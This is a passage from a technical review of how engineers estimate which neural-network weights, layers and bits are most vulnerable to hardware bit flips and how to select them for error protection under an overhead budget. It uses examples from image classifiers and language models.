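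In *Estimating Vulnerability of All Model Parameters in DNN* (2022), Zhang, Itsuji and colleagues injected faults into a few weights and used the results to train a much simpler model that predicts the effect of faults in all the others.

1. They picked a small random set of weights, flipped bits in each one and recorded the average loss of accuracy.
2. They described each weight by four numbers, which are its size, its gradient, the number of times the network uses it per image, and the position of its layer.
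3. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, to predict the loss of accuracy from these four numbers.
4. They added more injections and retrained the model until its predictions stopped improving.

In FP32 they flipped only exponent bits that were 0. In ResNet-18, 99.9996% of the other bits had no effect on accuracy when flipped, and skipping the other bits cut the number of injections by more than half.

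The table gives the R² of the predictions. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than giving every weight the average vulnerability, and a negative value means they are worse than that.

| Share of weights injected | ResNet-18, FP32 | ResNet-18, 8-bit | YOLOv3-tiny, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.40 | −0.10 | 0.07 |
| 0.01% | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 0.1% | 0.86 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
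| 1% | 0.88 | 0.57 | not tested |

When Zhang and colleagues used the gradient as the only input for the FP32 version of ResNet-18, R² fell to between −3.1 and −5.8, meaning the predictions were much less accurate than always guessing the mean.

They estimate that the method takes 0.21 hours for ResNet-18, compared with 733 hours for flipping every exponent bit that is 0. Both figures assume 40 images per injection, although the accuracy results for ResNet-18 come from 1,280. With more images, both methods would take longer, but the ratio of about 3,500 would hardly change.

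An engineer who only needs one failure rate per layer gains much less from the learned model. The 0.21-hour estimate involves 1,100 weights and 8 bits each, or 8,800 injections. The iterative sampling method used 15,416 injections to estimate a rate and margin of error for each of ResNet-20's 20 layers. The learned model's main benefit is that it also predicts which weights within a layer are fragile.

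Small layers are a weak point here as well. A random sample of 1,100 of ResNet-18's 11 million weights would usually include none from a layer with 2,000 weights, so the prediction model would have to extrapolate from other layers. Drawing the same number of weights from every layer would avoid this. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the predictions ranked the layers correctly.

### Transformers

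DeepVigor+ does not yet cover transformers. Ahmadilivani and colleagues expect the method to extend to them once someone models transformer-specific operations, but recent studies of language models suggest this will take some work.

*Rotated Robustness* (2026) describes random bit flips in an 8-bit version of OPT-125M, a small language model. In a window of 100 trials at three flips per 10,000 bits, most trials barely harmed the model, but five raised its perplexity above 100, and the worst raised it to 6,442. In the severe cases the researchers traced, the damaged weights all multiplied the same activation channel, whose values reached about 6 while those in surrounding channels mostly stayed within 0.2. An error in a weight changes the output by the error times the activation, so the same flip did about 30 times as much damage in that channel as elsewhere. A score based only on weight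 sizes would miss this, and an average over a layer would largely hide it.

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) reports that early and middle transformer blocks often correct errors on their own, because nonlinear functions and residual connections bring corrupted activations back towards normal values. Steps that reduce the number of dimensions amplify errors. An analytic method would have to model both effects.

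Chai and colleagues have calculated the vulnerability of whole language models without running a full campaign on each. They injected 500 faults into each of the main types of GPU instruction and estimated a model's overall vulnerability as

V = Σ pᵢ × vᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of executed instructions that belong to type i and vᵢ is the chance that a fault in one of them causes a crash or a wrong output. For instruction types they had not measured, they used the average of similar types. The results differed from direct injection by less than 24% for five of the six models and by 29.3% for the sixth. The formula tended to overestimate, which they attribute to dependencies between instructions, but it reproduced the differences between models well.

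The formula would be of little use for ranking the blocks within a model. The blocks of a typical language model all perform the same operations, so they would have almost the same instruction mix and score.

*From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) predicts, without injection, which test questions a bit flip in a language model's cache will cause the model to fail, but it does not predict which layers are fragile. No published analytic score appears to agree reliably with exact layer rankings of transformers, so sampled injection remains the safer choice for these models.

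The table compares the methods. The inference counts include every test image.

| Method | Inferences needed | Checked against | Networks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepVigor+, sampled (Ahmadilivani and colleagues) | about 2.4 million for ResNet-18 on ImageNet (23,858 runs of 100 images) | complete version, itself checked by exhaustive injection into the weights of 15% of channels; no rank test | six convolutional image classifiers, FP32 |
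| Gradient, or weight × gradient (Yvinec and colleagues) | forward and backward passes on 256 images | exact layer rankings, 43% fully correct on average | toy plain, residual and transformer networks; ResNet-50 |
| Hessian score (Weng and colleagues) | repeated forward and backward passes, no injections | exhaustive flips of weight bits, rank correlation 0.50 to 0.68 | four small networks with 5- to 8-bit weights |
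| Learned model (Zhang and colleagues) | about 360,000 for ResNet-18 at 40 images per injection | injection into all exponent bits of ResNet-18, R² of 0.82; no layer ranking | ResNet-18 in FP32 and 8-bit, YOLOv3-tiny |
| Instruction mix (Chai and colleagues) | 500 runs per measured instruction type | direct injection into whole models, within 24% for five of six | six language models; cannot separate similar blocks |

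## Choosing what to protect and checking the choice

If every layer takes the same extra time and memory to protect, an engineer who has scored the layers can protect the k layers whose errors do the most harm. The overhead usually differs, though, because running a layer twice adds as much time as the layer itself takes, and a spare copy of its weights takes as much memory as the original.

With unequal costs, the choice becomes a budget problem. Let hᵢ be the harm that faults in layer i cause, cᵢ the cost of protecting that layer, and C the largest overhead the system can accept. The engineer looks for the set of layers with

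the largest Σ hᵢ, subject to Σ cᵢ ≤ C.

The right measure of harm, hᵢ, depends on the fault rate. When faults are rare, hᵢ is the number of failures the layer causes per year, so it includes the layer's exposure to faults. When many bits flip at once, hᵢ is the layer's squared error ratio, which, unlike accuracy loss, adds up across layers.

### Harm avoided per unit of cost

A common shortcut is to divide the harm from errors in each layer by the extra computation needed to protect that layer, then protect layers from the highest ratio down until reaching a set limit. In this invented example, the limit is 20% extra computation.

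| Layer | Share of failures | Extra computation | Share per point of computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36% | 20% | 1.8 |
| B | 25% | 10% | 2.5 |
| C | 22% | 5% | 4.4 |
| D | 12% | 5% | 2.4 |
| E | 5% | 10% | 0.5 |

Sorting by harm alone puts A first. Protecting A uses the whole budget and prevents 36% of the failures. Sorting by harm per unit of overhead selects C, B and D, and protecting these three prevents 59% for the same overhead.

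The ratio often reduces to the failure rate per fault. If faults strike a layer in proportion to its running time, and duplicating the layer takes that same time again, the time cancels. The number of bits cancels in the same way when stored weights are protected with spare copies. The failure rate per fault is then the right score for choosing which layers to protect within a limited number of milliseconds or bytes, as with ViT-Tiny's final normalization layer.

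The shortcut can fail when a few layers take up most of the budget. Bolchini and colleagues published failure rates and running times for Comma, one of their two steering networks, which can be used to test this. The shares below are calculated from those figures.

| Layer | Failure rate per fault | Share of failures | Time to duplicate and check |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 8.2% | 24.7% | 76.6 ms |
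| Second convolution | 11.2% | 35.9% | 81.5 ms |
| Third convolution | 11.6% | 39.1% | 85.5 ms |
| First bias addition | 2.4% | 0.01% | 0.5 ms |
| Second bias addition | 43.2% | 0.3% | 0.2 ms |

With a budget of 160 ms, the shortcut takes the second bias addition and the third convolution. Neither of the other convolutions then fits, so it ends up preventing about 39% of the failures. The best choice is the first and second convolutions with both bias additions, which takes 159 ms and prevents 61%. (The shares are approximate. These figures imply that the unprotected network gives a usable output after about 90% of faults, while Bolchini and colleagues report 84%.)

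The shortcut falls short of the best set by at most the harm of the first layer that doesn't fit, so the loss is small in a network with many small layers but can be large in one with three big convolutions.

An exact answer takes little computing and no further fault injection. The program goes through the layers one at a time and records the greatest harm it can avoid for every possible budget b:

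best(i, b) = the larger of best(i − 1, b) and hᵢ + best(i − 1, b − cᵢ),

using only the first option if layer i costs more than b. With 153 layers and a budget divided into 1,000 steps, this takes 153,000 comparisons. Bolchini and colleagues used a genetic algorithm instead, which took almost a minute and returned a range of trade-offs between robustness and running time. Simply sorting layers by failure rate took about a second, and the resulting sets were either among the best trade-offs or very close to them, as the cancellation above would suggest.

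### Checking the chosen set

The scores describe single layers, so the engineer should test the whole set before relying on it. A full search over sets is unnecessary if the engineer does the following:

1. Protect the chosen layers, inject faults everywhere else at the expected bit error rate, and measure accuracy.
2. Replace one protected layer with one unprotected layer and measure again. Repeat this for every possible swap.

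Testing every swap takes k(N − k) runs. For 153 layers and k = 5, that is 5 × 148 = 740 runs, or about four hours at 20 seconds each. Testing every set would take 415 years, based on Huang and colleagues' example.

If the harm from errors adds up across layers and every layer takes the same overhead to protect, trying every swap of one protected layer for one unprotected layer is enough to check that the chosen set is the best. Any worse set leaves out a layer that does more harm than one it includes, so swapping those two would improve it. If a swap helps, either a score was wrong or some layers interact.

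When layers interact, swapping any one layer may make the chosen set worse even though the best set differs from it by two or more layers. For instance, two layers might be worth protecting only together. Testing all swaps of two layers for the 153-layer network would take 108,780 runs, or about 25 days.

When some layers take more overhead to protect than others, swapping one layer for another can miss a better set, even if the layers don't interact. In the Comma example, replacing the third convolution with either of the other two prevents fewer failures, but replacing it with both prevents many more. The engineer should therefore also try replacing one high-overhead layer with two lower-overhead ones.

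Noise can produce false improvements. The standard error for 1,000 images is about 1.5 points, as given earlier, so if 740 equally good swaps were each tested on different images, the best would score nearly five points above their average by chance. Using the same images and flipped bits in every run removes much of this noise. The engineer can then retest the ten best swaps with new images and new faults, and change the set only if the improvement remains.

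The expected bit error rate may also be too low for the check to work. If a system has one silent error per three million inferences, as estimated earlier for a shielded accelerator in orbit, nearly every run will show no loss. A better method is to inject exactly one fault per run, choosing its location in proportion to exposure, and count the failures that remain. At such low rates, faults in different layers almost never occur in the same run, so swaps would add no information beyond the single-layer failure rates. It is more useful to test whether the protection works by injecting faults into the protected system while its checking code is running.

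Neither test can reveal an unrealistic fault model, because both use the same kind of injected fault as the original scores.

### What selective protection has achieved

In 2020, Mahmoud and colleagues tested selective protection by duplicating feature maps instead of whole layers, assuming that memory was already protected. They defined a map's vulnerability as its share of the network's multiplications times the chance that an error in it would change the prediction. Starting with the most vulnerable maps, they duplicated the corresponding filters until the chosen maps accounted for a target share of the total vulnerability. A mismatch between the two copies of a map signals an error, and the system drops the extra copy before the next layer.

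On average, 30% of the maps accounted for 76% of the vulnerability. The maps differ in size, so duplicating that 30% can take more or less than 30% extra computation. SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, did especially well, covering 90% of the errors with less than 30% extra multiplications. Their claim of a tenfold improvement is based on the 10% of errors left uncovered. Coverage rose faster than computation in every network they tested, though the gap was smaller in some.

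Mahmoud and colleagues estimated vulnerability on 80% of the correctly classified images and checked the predicted coverage on the other 20%. The predictions were accurate, which rules out a ranking that works only for the images used to make it. They counted multiplications as a stand-in for running time.

In *Error Resilient Transformers*, Ma, Amarnath and colleagues (2026) tested where to put an error-detection module. The module uses a checksum to detect an error in a layer's output and then sets any value outside the normal range to zero. In each round, they tried it on every remaining type of layer and kept the placement that recovered the most accuracy. The table shows the results for an image classifier (ViT) and a text classifier (DistilBERT), with faults in the layers' outputs. The value and key layers are parts of the attention mechanism, and the feed-forward layers follow it in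 each block.

| Layer types protected so far | ViT | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.1% | 53.1% |
| Value | 70.8% | 58.2% |
| Value and key | not stated | 77.3% |
| Also the second feed-forward layer | 94.2% | 85.3% |
| Also the attention output layer | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Also the first feed-forward layer | 99.3% | 93.4% |
| Accuracy without faults | 99.3% | 92.9% |

In DistilBERT, the first placement recovered only 5.1 points and the second recovered 19.1, so the greedy search based its first choice on small differences. A swap check at the end would take little compute and help guard against a bad first choice.

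The final sets were also not very selective. Both classifiers recovered fully only after five of their six types of fully connected layer had modules, and a translation model needed modules at 12 of 19 possible positions to come within a point of its normal score. The method added only 2.6% to ViT's running time and 4.6% to that of the language model GPT-2, so leaving layers out saves little time.

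The choice also depended on where the faults occurred. Faults in layer outputs lowered ViT's accuracy by 61% in the value layers and 4% in the first feed-forward layers, relative to normal accuracy. Faults in stored weights lowered it by 24% and 80%, respectively. The feed-forward layers have four times as many weights, so their greater exposure to faults probably explains much of the reversal. An engineer who relied on the output-fault results to protect stored weights would have wrongly started with the value layers.

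Selective protection is most useful when the fragile layers are small. According to *SANAI*, a few early or narrow layers were fragile in every network studied but held few weights, while the large late layers were robust. Its method ranks layers by the accuracy lost when faults are injected into each one alone, then protects them in that order up to a set share of the network's weights.

*Quantum Tunneling-Aware Machine Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a small digit classifier with four layers of weights. The method scores each layer by its number of weights, its largest weight and its influence on the output. The first convolution scored 1,094, while the first fully connected layer, though large, scored 2. At a 10% chance of a bit flip, error correction with 2.5% overhead gave better accuracy when placed where the scores were highest than error correction with 12.5% overhead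 spread evenly. The targeted method left the large, robust layer unprotected until overhead passed 15%, while uniform protection used most of its overhead there. Soft errors cause far lower flip rates than this, and one small network is limited evidence for others.

Debnath and colleagues assigned layers to accelerators, which adds no redundancy. Their method achieved a 9.81-point gain while increasing latency by 2.38% and energy use by 3.34%. They selected two or three critical layers regardless of the network's depth to keep the search fast, so that number is not a guide to how many layers another system should protect.

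### Protecting bits instead of layers

Layers may be the wrong unit to protect, though they are convenient. In the FP32 vision transformer ViT-Tiny, errors in the top exponent bit caused about 96% of failures. An engineer could protect just that bit in every weight by grouping these bits from 64 weights at a time and adding the eight check bits that SECDED needs to each group. The table compares this with the usual SECDED protection of transformer block 4, the layer with the second-highest failure rate.

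| Protection | Check bits to store | Failures prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Top exponent bit of every weight | 86 KB | about 96% |
| Every bit of block 4 | 222 KB | about 12% |
| Every bit of every weight | 2.8 MB | nearly all |

These estimates assume that no group has two flips between checks. The difference is so large that uncertainty in the layer ranking hardly matters. Ordinary ECC memory protects whole words, so software would have to gather the scattered bits. But flips in weights persist, so the software could do this periodically instead of before every inference.

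A method with less overhead might need no check bits. If every weight in a layer is smaller than 2 in magnitude, its top exponent bit is always 0, and software can clear that bit when it reads the weights. The engineer must first check every weight. Hassan and Rehman (*UniCASE*, 2026) tested an older format that stores check bits in high bits assumed never to vary. With no faults, one version kept 78.5% accuracy on ResNet18 but fell to 1.0% on MobileNetV2, which normally scored 79.6%.

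Their own format protects bits according to how much damage their flips do, with the same rules in every layer, so an engineer who uses such a format does not need a layer ranking. It shortens each weight to 11 data bits and adds five check bits. Flips in the sign bit and the highest exponent information could lower accuracy by up to 80%, so these bits get correction for single flips and for two or three adjacent flips. Four moderately important bits get correction for single flips only, and the three lowest get none. Accuracy without faults stayed within one point of FP32, and the encoding and decoding logic was up to 30% smaller than for uniform protection of the same strength.

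Mubarik and colleagues measured how many low bits can go unprotected in 16 models, including language models, image generators and classifiers. They used a very harsh test, flipping the same bit in every value of a chosen part of the network. Every model's quality stayed within their limits with any one of the lowest 15 bits of FP32 flipped, the lowest six of FP16, or the lowest four of BF16, a 16-bit format with a wider exponent. Text-to-image generators tolerated the fewest, and many other models tolerated more.

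This leaves 17 bits of FP32 to protect, many more than the single bit that dominates in ViT-Tiny. Both results can hold because a mantissa bit that is harmless when it flips once can do damage when it flips in every value. The top exponent bit matters most when soft errors are rare, but memory that runs at low voltage and produces many errors needs more bits of each value protected.

Mubarik and colleagues designed a circuit based on these limits whose error correction takes 27.8% less area than uniform SECDED. The design covers only values computed during inference, such as activations and running totals, and weights keep full ECC.

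In integer networks, the top bit accounts for about three quarters of the squared error, so protecting it in every layer halves the total error ratio. Protecting the top two bits removes 15/16 of the squared error and cuts the ratio to a quarter of its original value. The next table applies these reductions to the earlier four-layer example with single-layer ratios of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, assuming 8-bit weights, layers of equal size and a code that corrects every flip in the bits it covers.

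| Protection | Extra memory | Remaining error ratio |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0.55 |
| Top bit, all layers | 1.6% | 0.27 |
| Top two bits, all layers | 3.1% | 0.14 |
| All bits, best two layers | 6.3% | 0.22 |

Protecting two bits of every weight works better than protecting the two worst layers and takes half the memory. Protecting whole layers is better only when a few small layers cause nearly all the disturbance. However, the rule describes average disturbance, and individual weights can be exceptions, as Ma and Bloom note. The engineer could test the rule with a short fault-injection campaign on the top two or three bits before finalizing the design.

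When a fault strikes the arithmetic, engineers can't protect only selected bits, because repeating a calculation repeats all of its bits. They can instead choose which operations to repeat. *Emulated Integrity Replica* (2026) describes a small digit-reading network on a programmable chip whose processor recomputes the multiplications that contribute most to each result. Checking about 25% of the multiplications in the fully connected layers, or 5% of those in the whole network, caught every misclassification seen in the tests. The tests covered only this network and one set of injected faults.

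Another approach does not require choosing which part of the network to protect. Cano-Páez and colleagues trained a small second network to detect from the main network's outputs when a damaged parameter had caused a wrong classification. It detected single errors with over 90% accuracy for five combinations of network and image set. False alarms could limit its use. At one silent error per three million inferences, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 30,000 false alarms for every real error.

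### Signs of a bad choice

An engineer who still wants to protect whole layers can repeat the selection under slightly different conditions. A set that changes is a warning, and the cause depends on what changed it:

- If a new random seed changes the set, the campaign was too small to separate the layers near the cut-off. Compare the total harm that the two sets prevent. If the totals are close, either set will do.
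- If the error rate changes the set, the scores probably mix exposure and fragility in different proportions. Measure at the rate the system will face. For a satellite that lets flips build up, test both soon after a reload and just before the next one.
- If the test data change the set, a few highly sensitive inputs, like those described in *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing*, may be dominating the scores. Use images from the intended application and rank the layers separately on two halves of them.
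- If the number format changes the set, rank the layers again after the final conversion. Mahmoud and colleagues found nearly the same relative vulnerabilities for floating-point and 8-bit errors, but their errors were bounded, so the result gives no assurance about exponent flips.

Layers that appear in the set every time are the safest to protect first, and any further measurements should go to the layers that appear only some of the time.
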